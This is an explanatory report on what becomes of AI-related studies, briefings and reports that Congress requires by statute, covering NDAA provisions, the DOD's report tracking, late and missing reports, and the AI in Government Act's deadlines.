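# What becomes of the AI studies and reports that Congress requires by law

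## What Congress asks for when it orders an AI report

The United States Congress often responds to a new problem by ordering a study of it. A law may require a cabinet secretary to report on a technology, require an agency to write a strategy for it, or create a commission and set a deadline for its findings. Each such provision is a mandate, meaning a passage in a federal statute that orders a named body to produce a study, strategy, plan, report, briefing or notice. The deliverable is what that body then hands over.

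A keyword search by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, found 3,359 mandates for reports in the laws of 2017 and 2018 (*Congressionally Mandated Reports*, 2020). Four acts contained more than half of them, and two of those four were National Defense Authorization Acts (NDAAs). The NDAA sets defence policy each year and is named for the fiscal year it covers, so the FY2019 NDAA became law in August 2018. That act included an early group of AI mandates, and Congress has added more since.

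The larger question is whether these orders equip the government to oversee frontier AI or substitute for that oversight. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, each of which can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering questions and analysing documents. Developers release new frontier models many times a year, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold observe in *The NDAA* (2026). But the framework for assessing AI models that Congress ordered from the Pentagon in December 2025 is not due until June 2027.

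Overseeing such models takes state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. It depends on staff, money, information, legal authority and continuity. An agency with the legal right to inspect a model still needs people who know how to test one, and it must keep them after the next election. A mandate most clearly supplies information. It may also supply staff, money or authority, depending on how Congress writes the clause.

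### Statutes, committee requests and executive orders

A mandate binds the agency because it is law. Congress also asks for reports through committee directions, which are requests in the written reports that committees publish to explain bills. Marchsteiner (2021), in *How Are Reporting Requirements Submitted to Congress?*, notes that these requests lack the force of law. Agencies may comply anyway, because the request shows what the committee wants and they want to protect their relationship with it. A committee direction becomes binding only if a statute incorporates it by reference.

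When the House Armed Services Committee took up the FY2027 NDAA, members offered both bill text and directive report language (DRL). One DRL item in the committee's *FY27 CITI EN BLOC 1*, a list of amendments, directs the Pentagon to assess how it will deploy code securely and modernise old software as AI-enabled cyber threats grow. The item may look much like a mandate to a Pentagon official, but ignoring it breaks no law.

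An executive order from the president binds executive agencies until a president withdraws it, while a statute lasts until Congress repeals it or it expires. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI contained over 100 requirements for agencies, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency that works for Congress. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed as part of the FY2021 NDAA, outlived the change of administration, and some of its duties run until January 2031. This durability matters for tasks that need years of steady work, though it does not guarantee that anyone is carrying out the law.

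### Four types of mandate

The Congressional Research Service sorts most reporting requirements, roughly, into notifications, descriptive reports, plans, and studies or evaluations.

Through a notification, Congress learns that an official has taken some action or is about to. Section 1061 of the FY2026 NDAA, for example, requires one when the Pentagon waives its review of an autonomous weapon. Under Pentagon Directive 3000.09, senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive that review for an urgent military need. The department then has 30 days to notify the congressional defence committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers) in writing. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified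 but may have a classified annex. Section 1061 does not give the committees power to block the waiver.

Descriptive reports set out facts about what agencies have done or spent. The National AI Initiative Act requires a committee of federal agencies to submit one every year within 90 days of the president's budget request. The report must show AI spending under the initiative at six named departments and agencies, for the fiscal year the request covers and the one before, and describe any AI research institutes they have set up. Fifteen congressional committees receive it.

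The same act also gave the agencies two years to write a strategic plan for AI research, data, computing and training, with goals and metrics for judging progress. They must update the plan at least every three years. The metrics are the useful part for a legislator, who can later hold the agencies to their own measures.

Congress orders studies on matters it does not yet understand well, and they usually end in recommendations. The Congressional Research Service cites the example of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in the FY2019 NDAA. The National AI Advisory Committee, a standing body of outside experts, does similar work. It must report its findings at least every three years, and its list of thirteen subjects includes "progress toward artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks.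 Congress was already asking about very advanced AI in a law that took effect in January 2021, but it asked for advice and gave the committee no authority over the companies that build such systems.

### One clause taken apart

In most mandates, Congress specifies what the report must contain, who must produce it, who receives it, when it is due, and whether it is one-time or recurring. Some mandates also include rules on publication or classified material.

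Section 1534 of the FY2026 NDAA is a short provision, with eight subsections, about the AI "sandbox", a secure and isolated computing environment where staff can try out AI tools without affecting the systems the department runs on. The legal archive AGORA reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (2025).

By 1 April 2026, the Secretary of Defense, acting through the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, must establish a task force to write the report. That officer chairs the task force, and its members include the chief information officers and chief AI officers of the military departments and the combatant commands.

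The task force must then collect the requirements that different parts of the department share, list the existing sandboxes, match requirements to sandboxes, use existing contracts to save money, speed up security approvals, and give users guidance. Nearly all of this work is for the department's own staff. The stated purposes include faster "responsible adoption" of AI, and the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* likewise presents the sandboxes as a way to accelerate experimentation, training and development.

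The chair must brief the congressional defence committees on "the goals and objectives of the Task Force" by 1 August 2026, and Congress itself receives nothing else. The task force ends on 1 January 2030.

Small drafting choices determine how much Congress will learn. The deadline is a calendar date rather than a number of days after enactment, and the Congressional Research Service warns that with a fixed date, any delay in passing the bill shortens the time the agency has. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, which left the department about fifteen weeks to form the task force. The briefing was due four months after that deadline, too early to cover much beyond the task force's plans. The clause requires nothing more during the task force's remaining three years and five months. It provides no money or new staff, and it does not require the department to publish anything.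 Both 2026 dates have passed without any easily found public sign of the task force or the briefing, but the department could have complied fully without making either public.

Basumallik and colleagues praise the section for giving as much weight to training ordinary staff as to testing models, but they say it has little on how a successful experiment moves out of the sandbox and into use. They suggest that Congress raise this at the briefing. A mandate of this kind creates an occasion for such a question, but someone on the committee still has to ask it.

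### Why legislators use mandates

The most obvious reason Congress orders a report is to get information. It depends heavily on the executive branch to learn how its laws are working, and a mandate sets a deadline and makes a particular official responsible for answering.

A second motive is to get an agency's attention. Officials have more tasks than time, and an order to write a plan can make them give a subject higher priority. Basumallik and colleagues see this potential in another part of the FY2026 NDAA, a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials on advanced AI. Programmes inside the department compete for its leaders' attention, and a report owed to Congress gives those leaders a reason to meet. But Basumallik and colleagues also caution that such a committee can become a formality.

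Congress can also use reporting mandates to prepare for legislation. On autonomous weapons, the reporting requirements came first. The FY2024 NDAA required a briefing within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on these weapons. The FY2025 NDAA added annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys. The waiver notices followed a year later. Then, in 2026, the armed services committees of both chambers drafted provisions on the policy itself for the FY2027 NDAA. The House committee's draft gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy and lists what the update must include, while the Senate committee's draft prescribes the policy in much more detail. By mid-October the bill had passed the full House and the Senate committee, as Cooper and Burke report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027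 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). This sequence is consistent with reports leading to rules, but it does not establish that the drafters relied on the reports. A public dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic, in which the directive figured prominently, may have mattered more.

Compromise is the motive that bears most on frontier AI. In the Congressional Research Service's example, members who disagree about giving the executive a new power settle on granting it and requiring reports on its use. An AI mandate can rest on a smaller compromise that grants no new power. A member who wants binding rules for AI developers and a member who wants none can both vote for a study. Critics call such reports a face-saving substitute for action. A more charitable reading is that a study is sometimes the most a majority will support, and that it keeps the issue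 under discussion until the votes change.

The NDAA makes such bargains easier to pass into law because it is one of the few bills that Congress treats as must-pass every year. A modest AI clause that might never get a vote on its own can pass alongside the bill's military policy.

### The statutes, 2018 to 2025

Most of the important AI mandates sit in a handful of laws, several of them inside an NDAA.

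| Enacted | Statute | Main AI orders |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | FY2019 NDAA | National Security Commission on AI, with recurring reports; a definition of AI that later laws reuse |
| December 2020 | AI in Government Act | Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on agencies' use of AI; agency plans to follow it |
| January 2021 | National AI Initiative Act, in the FY2021 NDAA | Strategic plan, yearly spending report, advisory committee, voluntary risk framework |
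| August 2022 | CHIPS Act | Work on AI standards; reports on federal AI scholarships |
| October 2022 | AI Training Act | Training on AI for federal buyers and programme managers |
| December 2022 | Advancing American AI Act, in the FY2023 NDAA | Public lists of agencies' AI uses; OMB briefings on AI contracts and pilot projects |
| December 2023 | FY2024 NDAA | Briefings on changes to the autonomous weapons directive |
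| December 2024 | FY2025 NDAA | Annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons, through 2029 |
| December 2025 | FY2026 NDAA | Steering committee on advanced AI, model assessment framework, sandbox task force, waiver notices |

OMB, which appears twice in the table, is the White House office that issues binding instructions to agencies.

The last row is the fullest, with nearly two dozen AI provisions in a single act, though not all of them are mandates. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes Section 1532, which bars the Pentagon from using or buying AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among others, with case-by-case waivers. Congress did not ask for a study first. Members can write a rule when they agree on what they want, and they put this one in the same part of the act as the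 sandbox task force.

### GAO's count of 94 requirements

In September 2025 GAO published a count of federal agencies' AI duties, which included 94 requirements and ten oversight and advisory groups. This was a count of current duties, not of reports owed to Congress. GAO reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three OMB documents, and kept only duties that were still current in July 2025 and that applied across the government or affected all of it. The count therefore excludes one-off reports that agencies had already delivered and orders that concerned a single department, including most of what Congress has asked of the Pentagon.

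Of the 94 requirements on GAO's list, 35 come from statutes, 38 from OMB memoranda and 21 from executive orders, going by the source GAO gives for each. A later administration can therefore replace most of them without going to Congress, though some of the OMB memoranda carry out duties that a statute imposes. OMB is responsible for 15 of the requirements. Its officials declined to meet GAO's auditors, and the office did not respond to GAO's request for comments on the draft.

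Four of the ten groups have a basis in statute: the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which dates from 1976; the National AI Initiative Office inside it; the National AI Advisory Committee; and an AI centre at the General Services Administration, the agency that handles much of the government's buying. GAO credits an act with establishing the centre but dates the centre to the autumn of 2019, more than a year before the act passed, so Congress seems to have written an existing body into law.

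Only six of the 35 statutory requirements directly call for something to go to Congress: two OMB briefings, an estimate of the funds that the AI initiative's coordination office needs, the yearly spending report, the advisory committee's report and a report on scholarships. Most of the others order agencies to do things such as appoint a committee, train buyers, support technical standards or keep a list of the AI they use.

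## How a required report is produced, tracked and enforced

An agency has to find a reporting mandate before it can respond to it. The fullest account of what happens next is GAO's *DOD Should Collect More Stakeholder Input and Performance Data* (2022), an audit of the Department of Defense (DOD). GAO interviewed officials from 11 of the department's components, which are the military services, staffs and offices that make it up. Those 11 accounted for more than 80 per cent of DOD's reporting requirements in fiscal year 2020. DOD uses the same process for reports on AI as for reports on other subjects, such as missile defence on Guam.

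### From the statute to the committee

Each year the staff of the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Legislative Affairs read the new defence acts and the accompanying committee reports to find requirements for reports or briefings. In *A Report on Reports*, two officials in that office compared the search to an Easter egg hunt through 4,000 or more pages (Kenney and Smith, 2023). They wrote the paper in May 2019, and the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, later obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act. Legislators use more than 80 terms for what they want, including "justify", "certify" and "exhibit", so a word search will not find every requirement. The staff took three months to identify 1,145 requirements for fiscal year 2019. Officials later told GAO that finding and assigning a year's requirements takes three to six months.

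A delay that long can use up most of the time before a deadline. Congress gave the Pentagon about fifteen weeks, until 1 April 2026, to form its AI sandbox task force. At the speed GAO recorded, the formal assignment would have come between mid-March and mid-June.

In practice the components do not wait. Officials from seven of the 11 said they could search the legislation for their own duties in days or weeks. This gives them a head start, but it means that two sets of people read the same bills. In Federal News Network's *Does the Pentagon skip too many of its congressional reporting duties?*, Katherine Yon Ebright, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, called the official timetable "preposterous" and said that junior staff at the center had done the same search in a week or two when they made it a priority. The components' speed supports her point about how long the reading takes, although each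 component looks only for what concerns it. Finding an office that accepts the job is harder than reading the bills.

The legislative affairs staff assign each requirement to a component in a tracking database called CHARRTS, which was more than 20 years old when GAO looked at it. A component can object if it thinks the work belongs elsewhere. One told GAO that the staff get more than 90 per cent of assignments right, but three others said they typically contest 10 to 20, 10 to 25, and 25 to 50 per cent of theirs. Officials blamed ambiguous wording in the legislation and doubt about what Congress wanted and who in the department was best placed to answer. The two sides usually settle these disputes by email, and CHARRTS records only the outcome. When the database lists two offices for one report, neither can tell whether the report needs both of them or one was listed by mistake. A clause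 that names the responsible official, as the sandbox clause does, avoids much of this confusion.

The component then assigns the report to one of its offices, which drafts it. CHARRTS does not connect to the components' daily work systems, so officials copy the details across by hand. Five of the 11 components also keep a separate spreadsheet. The office then circulates the draft through the department for review and signatures. If the deadline passes in the meantime, the component decides whether to send Congress an interim report.

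Finally, the component, or the legislative affairs office on its behalf, delivers the report and uploads a copy with the transmittal letter (the cover letter to Congress). The office will not close the report's CHARRTS entry without that letter, even if the component has a courier's receipt, so the system can list a report as late when it arrived on time.

For years the department sent most reports to Congress on paper. It read section 480 of title 10 of the US Code as making paper the default, whereas Ebright argues that the plain text requires electronic delivery. GAO described the section as providing for an electronic copy, which is closer to her reading. Committee staff told GAO that they had no easy way to find paper reports they had already received. The pandemic changed the practice, and in fiscal year 2021 more reports went to Congress electronically than on paper.

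*A Report on Reports* was itself a response to the FY2019 NDAA, which gave the department until 1 March 2019 to produce a plan for standardising its reports, with a cost estimate and a schedule. The paper is dated 28 May, nearly three months after the deadline, and GAO noted that it contained neither the estimate nor the schedule.

In one of the reforms that followed, the armed services committees, which accounted for about 74 per cent of the fiscal 2020 requirements, began sending the department spreadsheets listing what they had asked for. GAO made two further recommendations: that the legislative affairs office consult the components about its reforms, and that it set measurable goals and collect data on its own performance. The department agreed to both in 2022, but GAO still lists them as open. As of February 2026, the department had not issued the revised instruction that officials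 had said would address the components' concerns.

### More reports, and repeated attempts to abolish them

DOD counted 513 new reporting requirements from Congress in fiscal year 2000 and 1,429 in fiscal year 2020. Both figures include committee directions as well as mandates, and briefings as well as written reports. The growth was uneven. Kenney and Smith's yearly totals fall from 720 in fiscal 2010 to 458 in 2011, then climb past 1,000 by 2017.

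The department has treated binding and non-binding requests alike. Under its standing instruction, officials are to take "appropriate action" both on statutory requirements and on concerns that committees express in their reports. A mandate on AI therefore competes for staff time with hundreds of requests that have no legal force. Kenney and Smith wanted Congress to say which reports mattered most, and suggested that it put statutory ones first. Congressional staff had often told DOD officials that some reports were more important than others, without saying which. When the department tried to make that judgement itself in 2011, the House Armed Services Committee warned that deciding what was valuable to Congress was not the department's job.

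Congress has agreed for decades that it requires too many reports. *Congressional Reporting Requirements*, a 2005 law review comment by Pray, traces five acts meant to eliminate useless ones. In most rounds, the White House or the agencies listed reports to eliminate, and each congressional committee could then remove from the list any report it wanted to keep.

| Act | Reports proposed for removal | Outcome |
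|---|---|---|
| 1980 | About 260 | 131 eliminated or consolidated |
| 1982 | About 200 | 77 affected |
| 1986 | 240 | 25 affected |
| 1995 | No figure given | Nearly 200 eliminated; regular periodic reports to end after four years |
| 1998 | 400 | 187 affected |

The 1986 round was the least successful. Congress created 575 new requirements that year, 23 for every one that the act affected. GAO later blamed the agencies for not consulting the committees properly or explaining why particular reports should be eliminated. Members were unwilling to give up information on that basis. They had some reason to be careful. In a 1988 Congressional Research Service study of several hundred reports, one-third no longer served a useful purpose, so most presumably still did.

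In 2001 Sean O'Keefe, then at OMB, told a House subcommittee that Congress had imposed more than 250 reporting requirements in the two years after the latest round of eliminations, and that many duplicated ones it had just removed. Later that year Congress passed an act to preserve reports from NASA, the National Science Foundation and the federal oceans agency. A general expiry date is easier to enact than a list of reports to end, since no committee has to defend each item, but it also removes reports that someone was using.

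The armed services committees also tried to cut recurring reports. The FY2016 NDAA ordered DOD to list every recurring report still required by defence authorisation acts going back to 1987. Congress chose which to keep, but in the FY2017 NDAA it set even those to end on 31 December 2021. The number of new requirements kept rising, from 901 in fiscal 2016 to 1,429 in fiscal 2020.

The latest effort is the Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024, which has agencies list the reports they consider outdated or duplicative in the budget documents they send to Congress, starting with fiscal year 2026. The Congressional Data Coalition's *Interview with Dave Zvenyach* points to a weakness in this process: agencies keep lists of all the reports they believe they owe, but those lists are not public and nobody compiles them. A committee can therefore see which reports an agency wants to drop, but not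 the full list they come from.

### How late reports run

The broadest measurement of lateness dates from 1980, when Representative John Anderson asked GAO whether agencies chronically missed their deadlines. GAO's *Using Congressional Reporting Requirements in the Budget Process* (1980) compared due dates with recorded arrival dates for 1,132 reports from fiscal year 1979. Of these, 78 per cent were at least 31 days late, 67 per cent at least 91 days late, and half at least 181 days late. The remaining 246 reports, about a fifth, arrived on time or no more than 30 days late.

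Delays of that size did damage because nearly 59 per cent of the deadlines fell between roughly November and April, when Congress was gathering information for the budget. A report due in January but delivered six months late arrived in July, when members were already working on the spending bills. GAO judged that a report is of marginal use if it arrives after the decision it concerns.

These figures describe the paper-based government of the 1970s, so they cannot be used as a current rate. They also came from the House Clerk's records, which covered only reports addressed to the Speaker. There appears to have been no comparable government-wide check since. GAO's *A Systematic Management Approach Is Needed for Congressional Reporting Requirements* (1981) called for a system to monitor which reports were due and which had arrived. GAO eventually closed all of those recommendations as not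 implemented, after deciding to stop maintaining the database it would have used to follow up on them.

*Tracking Down the NDAA Reports* (Webert, Reynolds and Anderson, 2018) gives a smaller and more recent count, made in March 2018 from public sources and conversations with committee staff. The administration had submitted four of the 13 reports then due under the FY2018 NDAA. A strategy for Syria was more than six weeks overdue while Congress was debating the subject. Thirteen reports under one act are too few, and were checked too soon after its passage, to give a general rate, and some of the missing nine may have arrived soon afterwards. Webert and colleagues noted that the delays could have innocent causes, including vacant posts and the need for several agencies to agree on some subjects.

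GAO could not supply a better figure in 2022 because the department did not have one. Officials said they did not track timeliness consistently and that interest in it varied with leadership's priorities. About two-thirds of the department's active requirements also have no fixed date, since they fall due only when some event occurs. For example, the Pentagon must send the waiver notice for autonomous weapons only if it grants a waiver.

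Ebright says that DOD certainly has a shortfall, though its size is not publicly known. Some mandates require the department to post reports publicly as well as send them to Congress, but outside groups that look for them often find nothing. Members also keep demanding particular overdue reports, some of them years late. In one clear case, a December 2019 law required the president to report on the use of military force every 180 days, beginning in June 2020, but Just Security, a national security law journal, found that the first Trump administration never filed a report. Agencies have missed deadlines in the AI statutes too. The evidence is enough to say that reports are often late and some never arrive, but not to give a percentage.

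### Why no one can list what Congress has received

Checking whether agencies comply requires a list of the reports they owe and a list of the reports they have delivered, and Congress's lists are both incomplete.

House rules require the Clerk to publish a list each year of the reports that officials must make to Congress. Marchsteiner (2021) explains in *Strategies for Identifying Reporting Requirements and Submitted Reporting to Congress* that the list covers reports owed to Congress in general and omits those that a law sends to particular committees. It therefore leaves out much of what the Pentagon owes on AI, because those mandates usually name the congressional defence committees. The list also omits reports required by the most recent laws. The edition that the Clerk of the House (2026) issued on 3 January covers laws up to Public Law 119–47, so it excludes the FY2026 NDAA, which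 is Public Law 119–60.

The record of deliveries is also incomplete. When an agency sends a report to Congress as a whole, the clerks of each chamber publish a short notice in the *Congressional Record* and pass the document to a committee without keeping a copy. Marchsteiner warns that when an agency sends a report straight to a committee, there may be no public record of it. An oral briefing may leave no document.

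Congress tried to fix this in December 2022 with the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act, which it passed as part of the FY2023 NDAA. After an agency sends Congress a report covered by the act, it must now also submit an electronic copy to the Government Publishing Office (GPO), which posts it on a public website. In 2026 GPO announced that it held more than 1,000 reports from 90 agencies, twice the number it had in October 2024.

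The act covers reports that a statute requires to be sent to either chamber, regardless of the statute's age. It covers reports to committees only if a newer law requires them, and it exempts several committees entirely. A committee chair can ask GPO in writing not to post a report required by an older law, but GPO must then publish the request, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 44, §7247*, an unofficial copy of the law with a summary.

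In 2026 researchers tried to match the two lists, which share no reference number. The Congressional Data Coalition's *Who is complying with the CMRA?* describes how they extracted 3,297 mandates from the Clerk's 476-page PDF and compared them with 1,057 deposits at GPO. They first looked for deposits and mandates that cited the same statute, but this matched only 22 per cent of the deposits. They then gave a large language model each deposit and every listed mandate for the agency concerned, and asked which mandate the deposit answered. They checked the model's proposals against other evidence, such as overlapping citations and titles, and ran a second pass across all agencies because the Clerk's list sometimes puts a report under the wrong agency. That raised the share to 62 per cent, or 659 deposits. Those deposits covered just 266 of the 3,297 mandates, because several deposits can answer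 one recurring mandate.

A compliance rate would divide the reports delivered by the reports that fell due over the same period, but no public source gives either number for the whole government. The share of listed mandates with an apparent match on the GPO website, 266 of 3,297 or 8 per cent, can't stand in for that rate. The 266 leave out reports that agencies delivered to Congress but did not deposit, as well as deposits that the researchers failed to match. The 3,297 include mandates that required no report in the period, since deposits began only in October 2023 and some reports fall due only after a particular event. The Clerk's list also covers the courts, Congress's own offices and federally chartered private corporations, but the duty to deposit falls on federal agencies.

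The researchers also found a narrower, more robust result. Under every reading they tried of which mandates the act covers, from strict to generous, most mandates whose reports plausibly had to be deposited had nothing in the repository. This result covers only deposits, and some agencies may have sent their reports to Congress on time without depositing them.

The comparison also found gaps in the Clerk's list. The researchers could not match 395 deposits to any entry on it, even though an agency had filed each one as a report that Congress required. Removing repeats leaves 298 possible gaps. In the 68 strongest cases, the deposit cites a statute that appears nowhere in the list. The researchers read eight such statutes in full, and six explicitly ordered a report to a committee. One missing item is the Department of Education's *Condition of Education*, among its best-known publications.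 The list has no entries for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other bodies. Of the remaining possible gaps, 58 may be matches that the researchers missed, and 172 have yet to be checked against the letters that accompanied the reports.

In the researchers' first attempt, the software skipped six pages of the Clerk's PDF that run in a different direction from the rest. It therefore missed 47 mandates and every entry for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Left uncorrected, this error would have made required reports look as though no law required them. The researchers still plan to test the 426 later matches that rest on the language model's judgement.

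A failed search is evidence that a report was not delivered only if the law required publication, or if a committee, an auditor or the agency confirms that nothing came. The AI sandbox briefing, due in August 2026, could be delivered without turning up in a search. Its mandate is too recent for the January list, which also omits reports to particular committees, and a briefing doesn't have to produce a document for GPO.

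### What Congress can do about a missing report

Committee staff are usually the first to notice that a report is overdue, because they receive the reports and summarise what matters for the members. A phone call or letter takes little effort and may be enough if the report is only awaiting a signature. A letter can also put the failure on the public record. There seems to be no systematic evidence on how often letters work.

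The evidence is better for hearings. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein (2017) collected 14,431 "infractions", meaning criticisms of agencies in inspectors' reports, GAO's lists of management challenges or newspaper editorials. He recorded whether Congress held a hearing on each within a year, and whether the problem appeared again the year after. Infractions that got a hearing were 18.5 per cent less likely to recur than otherwise similar ones that did not.

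In one of his examples, an agency was late in meeting a requirement similar to a report. After faulty Firestone tyres killed more than a hundred people, Congress ordered the road safety agency to build a system for collecting data on accident claims by mid-2002. The agency moved slowly, and members of Congress criticised its head at a hearing in February 2002. Nine months later, the agency had finished the first phase.

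The study is only indirect evidence about overdue reports, because it covers waste, weak enforcement and much else, and Feinstein does not give a separate result for missing reports. Committees also choose which infractions get hearings, and they may choose those where the agency was already likely to give way, though comparing similar infractions reduces that problem. In Feinstein's account, hearings work because the full Congress might legislate if the agency does not change course, so a committee that would dislike the resulting law has a reason not to hold one. A committee divided over AI regulation could ignore an overdue AI study for the same reason.

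Withholding money is the strongest tool Congress regularly uses. In the FY2026 NDAA, it held back a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he met several conditions. The best known was releasing unedited video of US strikes on boats that the military accused of carrying drugs, but Deseret News (2025) reported that the conditions also covered "overdue quarterly reports" and a report on lessons from the war in Ukraine. Ebright recommends such holds because they penalize the department and let Congress show which of the department's thousand or more reports it cares about.

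Their record so far is mixed. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to go further in its version of the FY2027 NDAA, which would release no more than 25 per cent of the travel money until the committee received a new list of items. According to Defense News' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*, that list again included unedited video of the boat strikes, along with a report on support for Ukraine that the previous year's act had required. The first hold may have brought in some of what the committee wanted, but evidently not all of it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the House committee's bill contained no such cut, so whether the larger hold survived depended on negotiations between the chambers.

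Holds are also scarce because each one has to become law. That usually means getting it into a bill that the president will not veto, and Webert and colleagues thought such opportunities were rare. Members have used this one to address deadly strikes and a foreign war, and an overdue AI plan would have to compete with subjects like those for a place on the list.

### Whether a court would order an agency to report

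A mandate is law, so in principle a judge could order an official to obey it. Pray wrote in 2005 that no agency had refused outright to comply with one and that nobody had formally challenged the constitutionality of a particular requirement. The missing use-of-force reports, which are more recent, suggest that open refusals are unusual because an administration can simply fail to report.

Pray argues that a court probably could hear such a dispute. Federal judges decline to decide "political questions", which include matters that the Constitution leaves to another branch and matters for which the courts have no workable standard. He thinks neither description fits well here, because no clause of the Constitution deals with reporting requirements and the Supreme Court has often ruled on how far Congress may investigate.

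He then proposes two tests for whether a reporting requirement is valid. If the report concerns something plainly within Congress's power, such as how an agency is carrying out a recent statute, a court should uphold the requirement as long as it has a rational connection to that power. Most domestic AI mandates would easily pass this test. If Congress and the president share power over the subject, as they do with war and foreign affairs, the court should weigh Congress's need for the information against the burden on the executive and its interest in confidentiality. A narrow request with a clear purpose would be more likely to be upheld than a sweeping one. This second test could apply to some Pentagon AI mandates, especially those about weapons in use.

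Federal courts hear only plaintiffs with standing, which means a concrete injury of their own. A single member of Congress or an interested citizen may struggle to show that a missing report caused such an injury. Pray also concedes that a court has no formal way to make a president prepare a report. He expects Congress and the president to bargain instead, because each needs things from the other.

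Deadlines for regulations give some idea of what judicial enforcement can add. The R Street Institute's *Federal agency compliance with congressional regulatory deadlines* estimates that between 1995 and 2014 agencies met fewer than half of the deadlines Congress set in statutes, but nearly 80 per cent of those set by courts. Part of the gap may exist because a judge can hear from the agency about what is feasible before choosing a date. A court deadline also usually follows a lawsuit by someone the delayed rule would affect, such as a company or an environmental group. Outsiders seldom have that much at stake in a late report to Congress.

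## How civilian agencies met their AI deadlines

Compliance with the AI in Government Act of 2020 is easier to check than compliance with most AI statutes, because nearly all its duties have deadlines and most of its deliverables are public. Congress passed the act as part of a large spending law, which President Trump signed on 27 December 2020, 24 days before he left office. The act covers the AI that federal agencies buy and use, and places no duties on the companies that develop AI.

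### The act's duties, one by one

The act gave OMB 270 days to send every agency a memorandum on buying and using AI. The memorandum had to help agencies decide who was responsible for AI, recommend ways to remove barriers to its use, and identify good practices for finding and reducing discrimination. It also had to include a template for agencies' compliance plans. OMB had to publish a draft for comment before issuing the final version. Each agency then had 180 days to post either its plan or a written statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to.

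The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for the federal workforce, had 18 months to identify the skills that AI jobs need, create or update an official job category for AI work, estimate how many federal employees did such work, and forecast how many each agency would need in two and five years. It had to give two congressional committees a plan for doing all this within 120 days.

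| Duty | Who | Due | Done | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for the workforce duties, sent to two committees | OPM | 26 April 2021 | No public record | Unknown |
| Draft guidance on using AI | OMB | 25 June 2021 | November 2023 | 28 months |
| Final guidance | OMB | 23 September 2021 | 28 March 2024 | 30 months |
| List of AI skills | OPM | 27 June 2022 | July 2023 | 12 months |
| Staff estimates and forecasts | OPM | 27 June 2022 | By May 2024 | Up to 23 months |
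| AI job category | OPM | 27 June 2022 | Not by May 2024 | At least 22 months |
| Plans to follow the guidance | Each agency | Late September 2024 | 19 of 24 major agencies on time | A few weeks for the other five |
| First update of the guidance | OMB | 28 March 2026 | 3 April 2025 | None |

The agencies' deadline depended on when OMB met its own. Their plans would have been due in March 2022 if OMB had been on time, but its delay pushed the due date back two and a half years.

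OMB issued its guidance on agencies' use of AI only after a president ordered it to. According to *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), the White House announced in May 2023 that draft guidance would appear that summer, but it did not. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave OMB 150 days to issue the guidance. OMB published a draft two days later and the final memorandum on 28 March 2024, which was the 150th day and 30 months after the deadline in the statute.

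In May 2024 GAO noted that OMB still had not given agencies the template the act required. OMB apparently provided it before the plans were due, because a later study used an OMB template to assess them.

In January 2025 President Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise the Biden memorandum. OMB issued a new one on 3 April, about ten days after the president's deadline but almost a year before the statute's, which requires an update every two years. The new memorandum kept much of the old one. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told the government technology site FedScoop that it had retained "a significant number" of the earlier risk-management practices (FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The new memorandum also set a new deadline for agency plans, which the act requires within 180 days of each update.

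OPM's estimates and forecasts were supposed to show Congress and the agencies where the government lacked people who understood AI. They arrived up to two years late, and agencies planned their AI work without them in the meantime.

The act's section on the AI centre at the General Services Administration (GSA) had a five-year life and lapsed on 27 December 2025.

### What a search of the public record found in 2022

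Lawrence and colleagues, all then at Stanford, did the first systematic check of the act. They examined it together with two of Trump's executive orders, one from February 2019 on American leadership in AI and one from December 2020 on trustworthy AI in government. They broke the three documents into 45 requirements, one for each instruction that somebody "shall" do something, and searched for public evidence of each until 23 November 2022.

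A requirement was coded as implemented if its deliverable was found, even if it was late. For example, a report on cloud computing for AI research counted even though it came out about 16 months late. A requirement with a deadline was coded as not implemented if no public information confirmed that it had been carried out. Requirements that were too vague or too private to judge were coded as unknown.

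| Source | Requirements | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| 2020 order | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

These counts come from the section-by-section lists in the paper's appendix because the summary figures contain several errors. The main table swaps the headings "implemented" and "not implemented", so the act appears to have the best record when it had the worst. In the text, the number of implemented requirements is given as 11, or 27 per cent, but 27 per cent of 45 is 12, and the three categories add up only if the number is 12. One passage gives the unknown share for the 2020 order as 54 per cent, but the lists show 12 of 16, or 75 per cent. The abstract's "fewer than 40 percent" is correct but imprecise, since the share was just over a quarter.

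Agencies had implemented 12 of the 19 requirements whose status was clear. For more than half of all the requirements, outsiders could not tell whether agencies had complied, so the study does not show that agencies ignored most of them.

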